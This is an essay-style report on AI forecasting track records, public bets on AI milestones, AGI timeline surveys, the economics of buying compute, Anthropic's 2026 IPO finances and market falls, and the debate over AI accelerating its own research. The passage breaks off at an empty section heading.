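The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the questions were independent, gives them an advantage of about 65 to 1. That greatly exaggerates the evidence, because all four results depended on better language models, and a forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed all four.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those formulas easily produced accurate forecasts on the many questions about rare disasters that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

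The forecasters expected too much of two other technologies. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, so their underestimate of AI needs an explanation specific to AI.

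The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### Barnett's bets on both sides

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI timelines, has bet on both fast and slow AI progress. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the list included a score of 80% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Models have since passed 80% on MATH and won gold, so Barnett and Besiroglu appear to have lost.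 They could object that the terms refer to the IMO Grand Challenge, which requires public code.

In January 2023 Barnett bet Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, that an AI would earn an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Caplan had given ChatGPT one of his midterms and graded its answers a D. In March 2023 GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

A jump from D to A in about two months is striking, but it is based on one exam marked by one professor, Caplan, who knew he was marking a machine. The bet requires five A's out of six, which guards against a lucky result. The bet also tests the kind of ability GPT-4 was already good at showing, since a written exam gives the student all the information in advance and ends within an hour or two.

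### Marcus against Brundage

The best-known open bet requires AI to do much more than answer exam questions. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, agreed on ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists them in full. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Seven of the tasks are within reach of some ordinary adults or professionals:

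- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, with nothing made up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't an expert
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

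The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy discovery, all with little or no human help. Even if AI does everything on the list above, it must also do at least one of these three for Brundage to win.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance of success on each one to have a 91% chance of completing at least eight. The tasks are not independent or equally hard, so the 89% figure is only a rough guide to how confident someone should be to offer those terms.

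The odds reveal less than that because each man promised to donate his full stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Both men also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome, and they may take months. A task can count as passed even if no company has tried it, as long as an AI could have done it with about $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, the two men limited it to proofs that build on results already in computer-readable libraries and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20.

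In September 2026 Marcus said that "approximately zero" of the tasks had been solved. He is a party to the bet and did not go through the tasks one by one. By then, programmers such as Nolan Lawson were letting agents write most of their code, so the programming task may be closer to solved than Marcus suggested, though "bug-free" is a strict standard for 10,000 lines. Judging the three prize-level tasks depends far more on the judges' taste.

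Soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasts on the same site put the chance that AI would pass the novel-reading task before 2030 at 99%, and the chance for the proofs at 90%. These forecasters evidently expected models to do many of the tasks eventually, but doubted that they would do eight by the end of 2027.

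### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Betting on whoever expected the fastest progress would have lost money in 2025, although the record so far might seem to favor it. A researcher quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but none did. These problems are a handful of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward. The programmer Victor Taelin defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could. He was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have such a program by the end of the year, but the company did not.

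*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a more careful example. It describes how AI might develop through 2027, when AI systems would take over much of AI research. The group included many quantitative predictions so that people could check the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared those for the first year with events, and in February 2026 the group estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

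At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, three years of its events would take about four years and seven months. The pace could change, because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario. An early delay could therefore shrink or grow later.

A single percentage also averages measures that can change by very different amounts, so a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about another. In March 2026, a reader of the group's blog asked GPT-5.4 Pro for an update and got a suggested figure of 70%. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI's score on a test of operating a computer had risen from 47.3% to 75.0%, but its score on a difficult programming benchmark only from 55.6% to 57.7%.

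AI progress again outpaced some forecasts in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra made ten qualitative predictions for the year and forecast METR's time horizon. By early March she considered the time-horizon forecast clearly too low. She reviewed the ten predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with five months of the year left. She had thought that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. A run of new theorems had persuaded her that she was wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

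Few wagers are about whether spending on AI will earn a return. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), bet on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. At those odds, Remmelt only needed to think a crash at least 17% likely, so he could take the bet even if he expected to lose it. Marcus has already asked for his money because AI companies' revenue has grown so quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for instance, rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. But a crash can follow fast revenue growth if investors expected even more, and the bet's outcome will be weak evidence of whether they eventually recover their money.

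### Dates for general AI

Forecasting questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have not resolved, so readers can track only how the forecasts change. Metaculus's median date for "weakly general" AI moved from 2027 to 2028, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old Atari game. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the site's forecasters gave a more demanding kind of AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

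Over a longer period, forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on criteria like Metaculus's once put AGI about 50 years away and by 2025 put it about five years away. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The same respondents put the full automation of jobs 69 years later, in 2116, even though the two questions sound alike. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

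The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the institute's definition, AGI must be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

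The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as experts did in its 2022 tournament. This does not show that a forecast of 2050 is too late, because an expert who is wrong about next year's test scores could still be right that companies will need decades to automate every kind of office work.

Summaries of such panels also need careful reading. In February 2026 the institute reported when its superforecasters thought AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was much less bullish than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

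By October 2026, some shorter forecasts were moving earlier again. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that expected dates for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, kept getting earlier and were moving into 2027.

### Why benchmark questions resolve sooner

Forecasting questions about benchmarks are usually decided by the best score that anyone reports. Dozens of teams may try, and one high score is enough, as with Minerva's on MATH. A forecaster who predicts a typical model's score will therefore guess too low. Developers can also see the test and train models for that kind of problem. Progress was slower than expected on the altered-picture task in Steinhardt's contest, which fewer laboratories had a commercial reason to work on.

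Progress from a low score is easy to underestimate because even a few more points seem hard to gain. When the best model solves 7% of the problems, a model that learns to do algebra reliably can suddenly solve a large share of the rest. A reader of Steinhardt's first report pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had looked up such cases would have used a much wider range for MATH.

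A broad question usually requires several conditions to be met. Brundage needs eight successes, and "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass every test. Many broad questions also include work in the physical world or approval by human judges. If four conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is only 41%, so a forecaster can think each condition is likely and still expect the overall answer to be no.

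The timing of resolution also creates a bias. Suppose forecasters ask 100 questions about whether something will happen within six years, and half of the events will happen, spread evenly over that time. After two years about 17 questions will have resolved, all of them to yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline. Anyone who studied only those 17 would conclude that AI always beats expectations. Steinhardt's questions avoided this bias because they asked for a score on a fixed date, so the surprises of 2022 are better evidence than a list of milestones reached early.

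Forecasting results also depend on the choice of questions. Researchers build benchmarks from problems that current models fail, so scores have more room to rise than to fall. A contest with different questions, such as whether models would stop inventing facts by a certain date, might have proved the optimists wrong.

The people who bet are also a selected group. Steinhardt thought that experts who register formal forecasts are more likely to be right than those who only share their views in conversation, partly because they put in more effort. Public bettors tend to be confident people with unusual views, and they bet only where they disagree. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world, but the best test they could find was a school mathematics contest that both expected AI to fail. Christiano wrote that other questions were more relevant to their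 argument, but they couldn't find one on which their predictions differed.

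## Buying compute ahead of demand, 2024 to 2026

The largest bets on AI progress are orders for chips and data centres. Miles Brundage risked $20,000 in his wager with Marcus, whereas Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it on compute. Ordering too much can bankrupt a laboratory, and ordering too little forces it to turn customers away.

### Why a laboratory orders so early

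In early 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic therefore had to decide then how much compute it would have in late 2027, without knowing how good its models would be by that time or what customers would pay for them.

Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei said that if he ordered compute on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Because the contracts would run for several years, he estimated the total order at $5 trillion.

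He was more confident about how fast the models would improve than about how soon they would earn money. He guessed that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, but thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, and conceivably five, to follow. Even a cure that AI discovered would have to be tested, manufactured and approved by regulators. A laboratory could therefore be right about how quickly its models would improve and still go bankrupt because customers were slow to adopt them.

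Patel objected that someone who expected a country of geniuses would buy all the compute he could get, especially if a competitor might. Amodei answered that extra training compute brings diminishing gains. If a laboratory raised training's share of its compute from 50% to 70%, it would have 1.4 times as much training compute, which under the 2020 scaling law would lower the loss by less than 2%.

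Patel had a point, since Amodei was ordering compute like someone with a longer forecast. But Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute that year and tripling that amount annually, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That would come to several trillion dollars a year by 2029, so on his figures the industry was collectively making the bet he thought too dangerous for one company.

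### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $10 billion of revenue orders $60 billion of compute for a year in which it expects revenue to grow tenfold. If revenue reaches $100 billion, the firm has $40 billion left for salaries and everything else. If revenue triples to $30 billion, which would be exceptional growth in almost any other business, the firm can pay only half of its compute bill.

The firm could have ordered $18 billion of compute instead. At the same ratio of compute to sales, that would serve at most $30 billion of demand.

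| Growth in demand | Left after a $60 billion order | Left after an $18 billion order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $30 billion short | $12 billion |
| 6 times | $0 | $12 billion, with $30 billion of sales lost |
| 10 times | $40 billion | $12 billion, with $70 billion of sales lost |

If revenue can only grow threefold or tenfold, the larger order earns more on average when tenfold growth has more than a 60% chance. But at 60% the firm would also have a 40% chance of a bill it could not pay, so a sensible manager would want better odds or a lot of cash. Cash matters because the demand may still come, only later than the firm planned. If revenue triples again the following year, to $90 billion, the firm can pay another $60 billion bill and have $30 billion left. A firm that starts with $30 billion in the bank can cover the first year's shortfall and stay in business until then.

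A firm can also rent out compute it doesn't need. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published by Second Thoughts (2026), describes how Elon Musk's xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and handed it to Anthropic. This works only while other firms are short of chips, so it won't help if the whole industry overestimates demand and everyone tries to rent out compute at once.

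Amodei concluded from the same reasoning that a laboratory's profit mostly reflects errors in its demand forecast. In his simplified case, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short of the forecast, the company has more compute for research but earns less or loses money. Higher demand raises profit but leaves less compute for research, so a very profitable year may mean that the company bought too little compute.

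### Demand outruns Anthropic's order

Anthropic bought too little compute for early 2026. In May Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that growth in the first quarter had been equivalent to about 80-fold a year. Revenue that triples in a quarter is growing at about that rate, because four triplings multiply it by 81.

The shortage affected customers. Second Thoughts reported frequent outages and said that Anthropic had accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times while trying to free up compute. One of these problems took more than a month to fix. Frustrated programmers could switch to OpenAI's coding agent, which was improving at the time.

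Anthropic responded by renting more compute, agreeing between May and October to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. That would help Anthropic greatly if growth stopped, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI and so competes with Anthropic, could take the chips back when Anthropic most needs them.

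Revenue grew 140% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, a pace of less than fivefold a year. A company that had ordered compute in April for 80-fold growth would have been in serious trouble by autumn.

Tenfold growth was a good guess for the whole year. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. Two more monthly increases of that size would take it just past $100 billion by the end of December. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's compute orders would not cover the full tenfold case, so the shortage was partly a result of his caution.

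### Cahn and Goldman Sachs ask about returns

Investors had begun to question the spending by June 2024, when David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in *AI's $600B Question* how much revenue the industry needed. He expected Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to reach a yearly rate of about $150 billion by the end of 2024. He doubled that because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies that use the data centre want a gross margin of about 50%, which brought the total to $600 billion. On generous assumptions, he estimated that actual AI revenue would be about $100 billion, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

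Because chips work for several years, the industry has more time to find the revenue, but the annual amount it must eventually find is the same. If chips last five years, each year's purchases have to bring in only $120 billion annually. But companies buy new chips every year, so after five years of steady buying, they have five sets of chips that together must bring in $600 billion a year.

In October 2025 Cahn wrote, as quoted by Landymore, that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. He did not predict that models would stop improving, but on his view moderately better models would not be enough for the spending to earn a return. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagreed. He pointed out that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year, and thought that AI could repay a comparable sum by changing advertising, search and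 software.

Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* in the same month as Cahn's essay. Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, expected companies to spend about $1 trillion on AI and asked what problem it would solve that was worth that much. He argued that AI was a costly way to replace low-wage work, whereas the internet had been cheaper than what it replaced from the start. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the bank that AI would add only about 1% to American output over ten years. Others at Goldman disagreed in the same report, including an economist who forecast a gain of about 6%.

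Later prices have not supported Covello's point about cost. The price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Lower prices help customers, but a laboratory has to sell about 33 times as much processing to earn the same revenue. Covello's question about returns was therefore harder to settle than his claim about prices.

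### The case for spending anyway

The large technology companies replied that spending too little was the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the equipment elsewhere in its business, but that falling behind during such a change would do far more harm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also said he would rather build capacity too early than too late.

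The argument is stronger for Alphabet than for Anthropic. Alphabet can use spare chips to run search and advertising, and in 2024 it could pay for them out of profits. A laboratory like Anthropic has no such business. Pichai's reasoning also leaves out the risk that companies will collectively overbuild. Each may be right to fear falling behind the others, but if they all build for that reason, they can still end up with more chips than customers will pay for.

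Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness*, also published in June 2024, that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He reached this conclusion by extending the trends in compute and in the efficiency of training methods. He expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and thought a single company might reach a $100 billion annual rate of AI revenue around the middle of 2026.

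His investment forecast looks very good. In November 2026, analysts expected Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to NDTV Profit. His revenue forecast was somewhat early, since Anthropic was at $81 billion at the end of October. Neither result shows whether he was right about AGI, because companies can invest heavily on a mistaken expectation.

Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, named after the essay, that invested in companies he expected to profit from the building boom, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Six months of gains in a rising market are weak evidence of foresight, but the choice of shares was sensible for someone with his views, because suppliers of chips and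 power can profit from the race whichever laboratory wins.

### What a stall would do

In late 2025, Yoshua Bengio warned that a stall in AI progress, though unlikely, could set off a financial crash because many of the people putting trillions into AI were counting on advances to continue at about the current pace.

Anthropic's accounts show how such a crash could spread. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, a Hungarian review of the industry, reports that only 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Training, research and free users accounted for most of the rest. If laboratories concluded that further training would bring little, they would buy far fewer chips, even if every existing customer stayed. Chipmakers would lose orders first. Anthropic would keep its revenue for a time but would still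 owe money for data centres it had reserved to train models.

The revenue might not last either. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter. If a laboratory's new model is no better than its old one, it will soon face cheaper copies, so a stall in improvement could reduce what customers pay as well as how much compute laboratories buy. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay, and companies don't receive the revenue they have promised one another.

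When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, the fund manager Invesco expected the effect on markets to pass within weeks. It reasoned that demand for compute comes from both better models and wider adoption, and that adoption would continue even if models improved more slowly. It also doubted that the laboratories would slow down, since Anthropic had not changed its investment plans. Invesco said it would change its mind if growth in demand for compute weakened, but it saw no sign of this in cloud companies' results or in the price of renting Nvidia's chips.

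Adoption could keep the existing data centres busy, as Invesco argued. It is less clear that adoption could fill the ones under construction, which companies ordered expecting models to improve as well.

### An interest-rate test

Share prices reflect beliefs about which companies will profit as well as beliefs about AI. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that avoids this problem. They argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if investors expect AI to make the whole economy grow very fast.

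People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand a higher return. A standard formula in economics expresses this:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ measures people's impatience. θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the real rate rises to 11%, and a bond that pays a fixed sum in ten years loses more than half its price.

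Anyone confident of such growth could make a lot of money by betting against long-term bonds before other investors came to expect it too. Rates were low when the three economists first made this argument in early 2023, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within about 30 years. They also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, an assumption their test depends on.

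In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell. By the formula, that means investors lowered their growth expectations or came to think extreme outcomes less likely.

There are several objections. Yields respond to how a release compares with expectations, so they can fall after a good model if investors had expected a better one. They also respond to inflation figures and central banks, and these effects are hard to separate from those of a small number of releases. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies, office workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which would lower rates even as the economy grew faster. Finally, the market may be wrong, since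 few investors can afford to hold a losing bet against bonds for ten years while they wait for others to agree.

Interest rates were no longer low in late 2026, when Világgazdaság described the yield on ten-year American government bonds as persistently high. That could be the sign that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were looking for. But companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt that year, and heavy borrowing tends to raise interest rates whether or not the borrowers' expectations prove correct. Interest rates were a clearer test in 2023, before AI companies borrowed so much.

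### Spending and revenue by late 2026

Tom's Hardware put the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. The analysts' forecast of $1.04 trillion for 2027 would add more than 40% to that. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, doubts that the companies will spend that much, because lenders have become more reluctant. NDTV Profit's summary of his report says that AI investment accounted for about two-thirds of American economic growth in the year to September 2026. It also says that Amazon had negative cash flow of $35 billion in September and Alphabet had negative cash flow of $9 billion, so Alphabet's profits no longer paid for its building programme.

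Google's quarterly cloud revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's had grown 39% to $46 billion. Adding these figures to the laboratories' revenue could count some customer payments twice, because Anthropic pays both companies for compute.

Laboratories' revenue is reported as either annualized or booked. An annualized figure scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, while booked revenue is what the company earned over the year. The two differ widely for a company growing this fast. In the table below, the annualized figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Amodei's account in The Decoder, and the booked figures for those years come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

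| Year | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Booked revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $41 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | $9–10 billion | $4.59 billion |
| 2026 | $81 billion (end of October) | $33.24 billion (nine months) |

The figures in both columns grew about tenfold a year until 2025, so Amodei's description of the trend was fair. But comparing annualized revenue with a year's spending makes the business look about twice as large as it was.

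OpenAI's accounts are not public, but Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that the company now expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and may use up $45 billion of cash, about 80% more than it had forecast.

By Cahn's method, the $725 billion of spending planned for 2026 would need about $1.45 trillion of revenue, or $290 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Anthropic and OpenAI together will probably take in less than $100 billion in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because other companies also earn money from AI and some of the spending is unrelated to it. Revenue has grown faster than Cahn's critics could reasonably have hoped, but spending has grown too, so the gap has not closed since 2024.

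### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 to sell shares for the first time. Its prospectus, the document a company must give prospective shareholders, was the first detailed public account of what a leading laboratory had promised to pay. News outlets reported very different totals.

| Reported by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | $518 billion | Spending over a decade in an earlier, confidential draft |
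| UA.News | $542–567 billion | Signed agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| IBTimes UK | up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, with firm and possible spending combined |
| Financial Express | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September |

The totals in the table use different definitions, so their rise does not measure new orders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns about this difference for two of them. The last total comes from the amended prospectus of early November, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the compute. According to The Indian Express, it has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

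Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use and can use less at any time. Some were already uneasy about the cost. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". An Observer column, *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), adds that many large companies still use AI only for basic tasks that older models handle well.

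Anthropic looks able to pay its bills for the next year. It owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its annualized revenue was higher than that. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. In the worked example, a cash reserve kept the firm in business through a year of slow growth.

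Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion is an accounting entry. Anthropic had taken loans that lenders could convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. The operating result, which leaves this out, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

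The later years depend on revenue growth. Observer reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Marcus sees no chance of this, and Mowshowitz calls the projection modest in many ways. Revenue would have to double about every 16 months to reach the forecast from $81 billion at the end of October 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for Anthropic, it was growing fast enough to double in less than six months. The forecast therefore allows for a sharp slowdown, but not for a price war that keeps revenue flat. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led the share sale, do not expect Anthropic to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

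Investors bought the shares eagerly at first. Anthropic sold 980 million of them at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale on record. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and three other chip companies invested another $26 billion privately. Anthropic buys chips or computing services from several of these investors, so some of the money will return to them as sales. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading but were well below $83 less than a week later.

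### The fall of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply on 24 and 25 November. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that Nvidia lost 6% on the 24th and another 4.6% in early trading on the 25th, when Anthropic was down 5.6%. The server maker HPE had fallen 16.3% after raising its forecast for the year. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips that it rents to AI companies, reached almost 18%.

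If CoreWeave's lenders could earn 5% safely and would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, a yield of 18% would only just compensate them for a one-in-six chance of default each year. Lenders also want extra return for taking a risk, so they probably thought the chance was lower than that, but it was still high for a company with so many orders.

Some of November's turmoil was unrelated to AI's prospects. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that the board brought him back on 23 November and the shares jumped. Part of the next day's fall reversed that jump. Anthropic's share price was also vulnerable because, according to The Tech Portal, existing owners could sell about 3.6 billion shares before the usual waiting period ended, more than three times as many as the company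 had just sold to the public.

Reuters names three broader causes: the rising cost of data centres, the debt behind them, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made stricter AI rules and obstacles to construction more likely. It does not list doubt about the models as a cause. Such doubt would have been surprising then, because METR had reported on 20 November that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and two days later OpenAI had published figures that showed its training loss falling faster than before.

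A similar fall a year earlier also came while models were improving. CoreWeave and Oracle together lost about $400 billion, or roughly 40% of their market value, in the two months after mid-October 2025, according to Semafor's *AI’s frontmen are blowing it*. In those same weeks, many programmers decided that coding agents had begun to work. Semafor's *US tech stocks slide as bubble concerns mount* (2025) points to Oracle's debt, which was five times its shareholders' equity, while Alphabet's was 9% of its equity.

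The bond market in 2026 also suggests that investors were more worried about debt than about the models. Over three months, the extra interest that lenders demanded rose by 5.6 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.8 points for Oracle, Világgazdaság reports. Investors were hardest on the companies that had borrowed most. If they had mainly lost faith in the models, they should have been hardest on the laboratories. The pattern was not perfect, since the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt also reached a record.

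Still, worry about returns is partly a judgement about models. An investor who believed Amodei's forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 would have seen CoreWeave's bonds at 18% as a bargain. Those who sold the bonds may have agreed with Amodei that models would keep improving and doubted only that the revenue would arrive before the debts fell due.

Expensive debt can also slow the improvement of models. If a company like CoreWeave had to borrow $10 billion at 18% instead of 8%, it would pay an extra $1 billion a year in interest and might cancel a planned data centre. The laboratory that had planned to rent it would then be unable to serve some customers or train a model on time. Világgazdaság reports that investors' mood had improved by December, but yields remained high. A laboratory ordering compute for 2028 therefore had to consider whether its suppliers could still afford to build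 it.

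## 2026: the dispute over whether AI is speeding up its own development

In 2026, AI models were doing part of the research at the companies that make them. If they did enough of it, the next models would come sooner than past trends implied, which gave laboratories ordering chips for 2028 a new reason to revise their forecasts.

The extreme form of AI speeding up its own development is recursive self-improvement (RSI) without human help. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still controlled the work at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The dispute was therefore about the weaker claim that AI helped researchers enough to make models improve measurably faster.

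The claim that AI is speeding up its own development requires evidence that models are improving faster than before and that AI's help is the reason. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models. People had developed those models when AI could do little research.

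Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, includes a test for whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A doubling matters for safety because it halves the time people have to prepare for each new level of ability.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if those models overrate AI's contribution.

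The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the time and run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way alone, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. But the 26% leaves out Claude's help with research that people lead.

Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The two data points, 1% in February and 26% in August, can support very different dates. A straight line through them reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, gets there around February 2027. The last tenth of the work may also be the hardest to automate.

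### Counting code and asking staff

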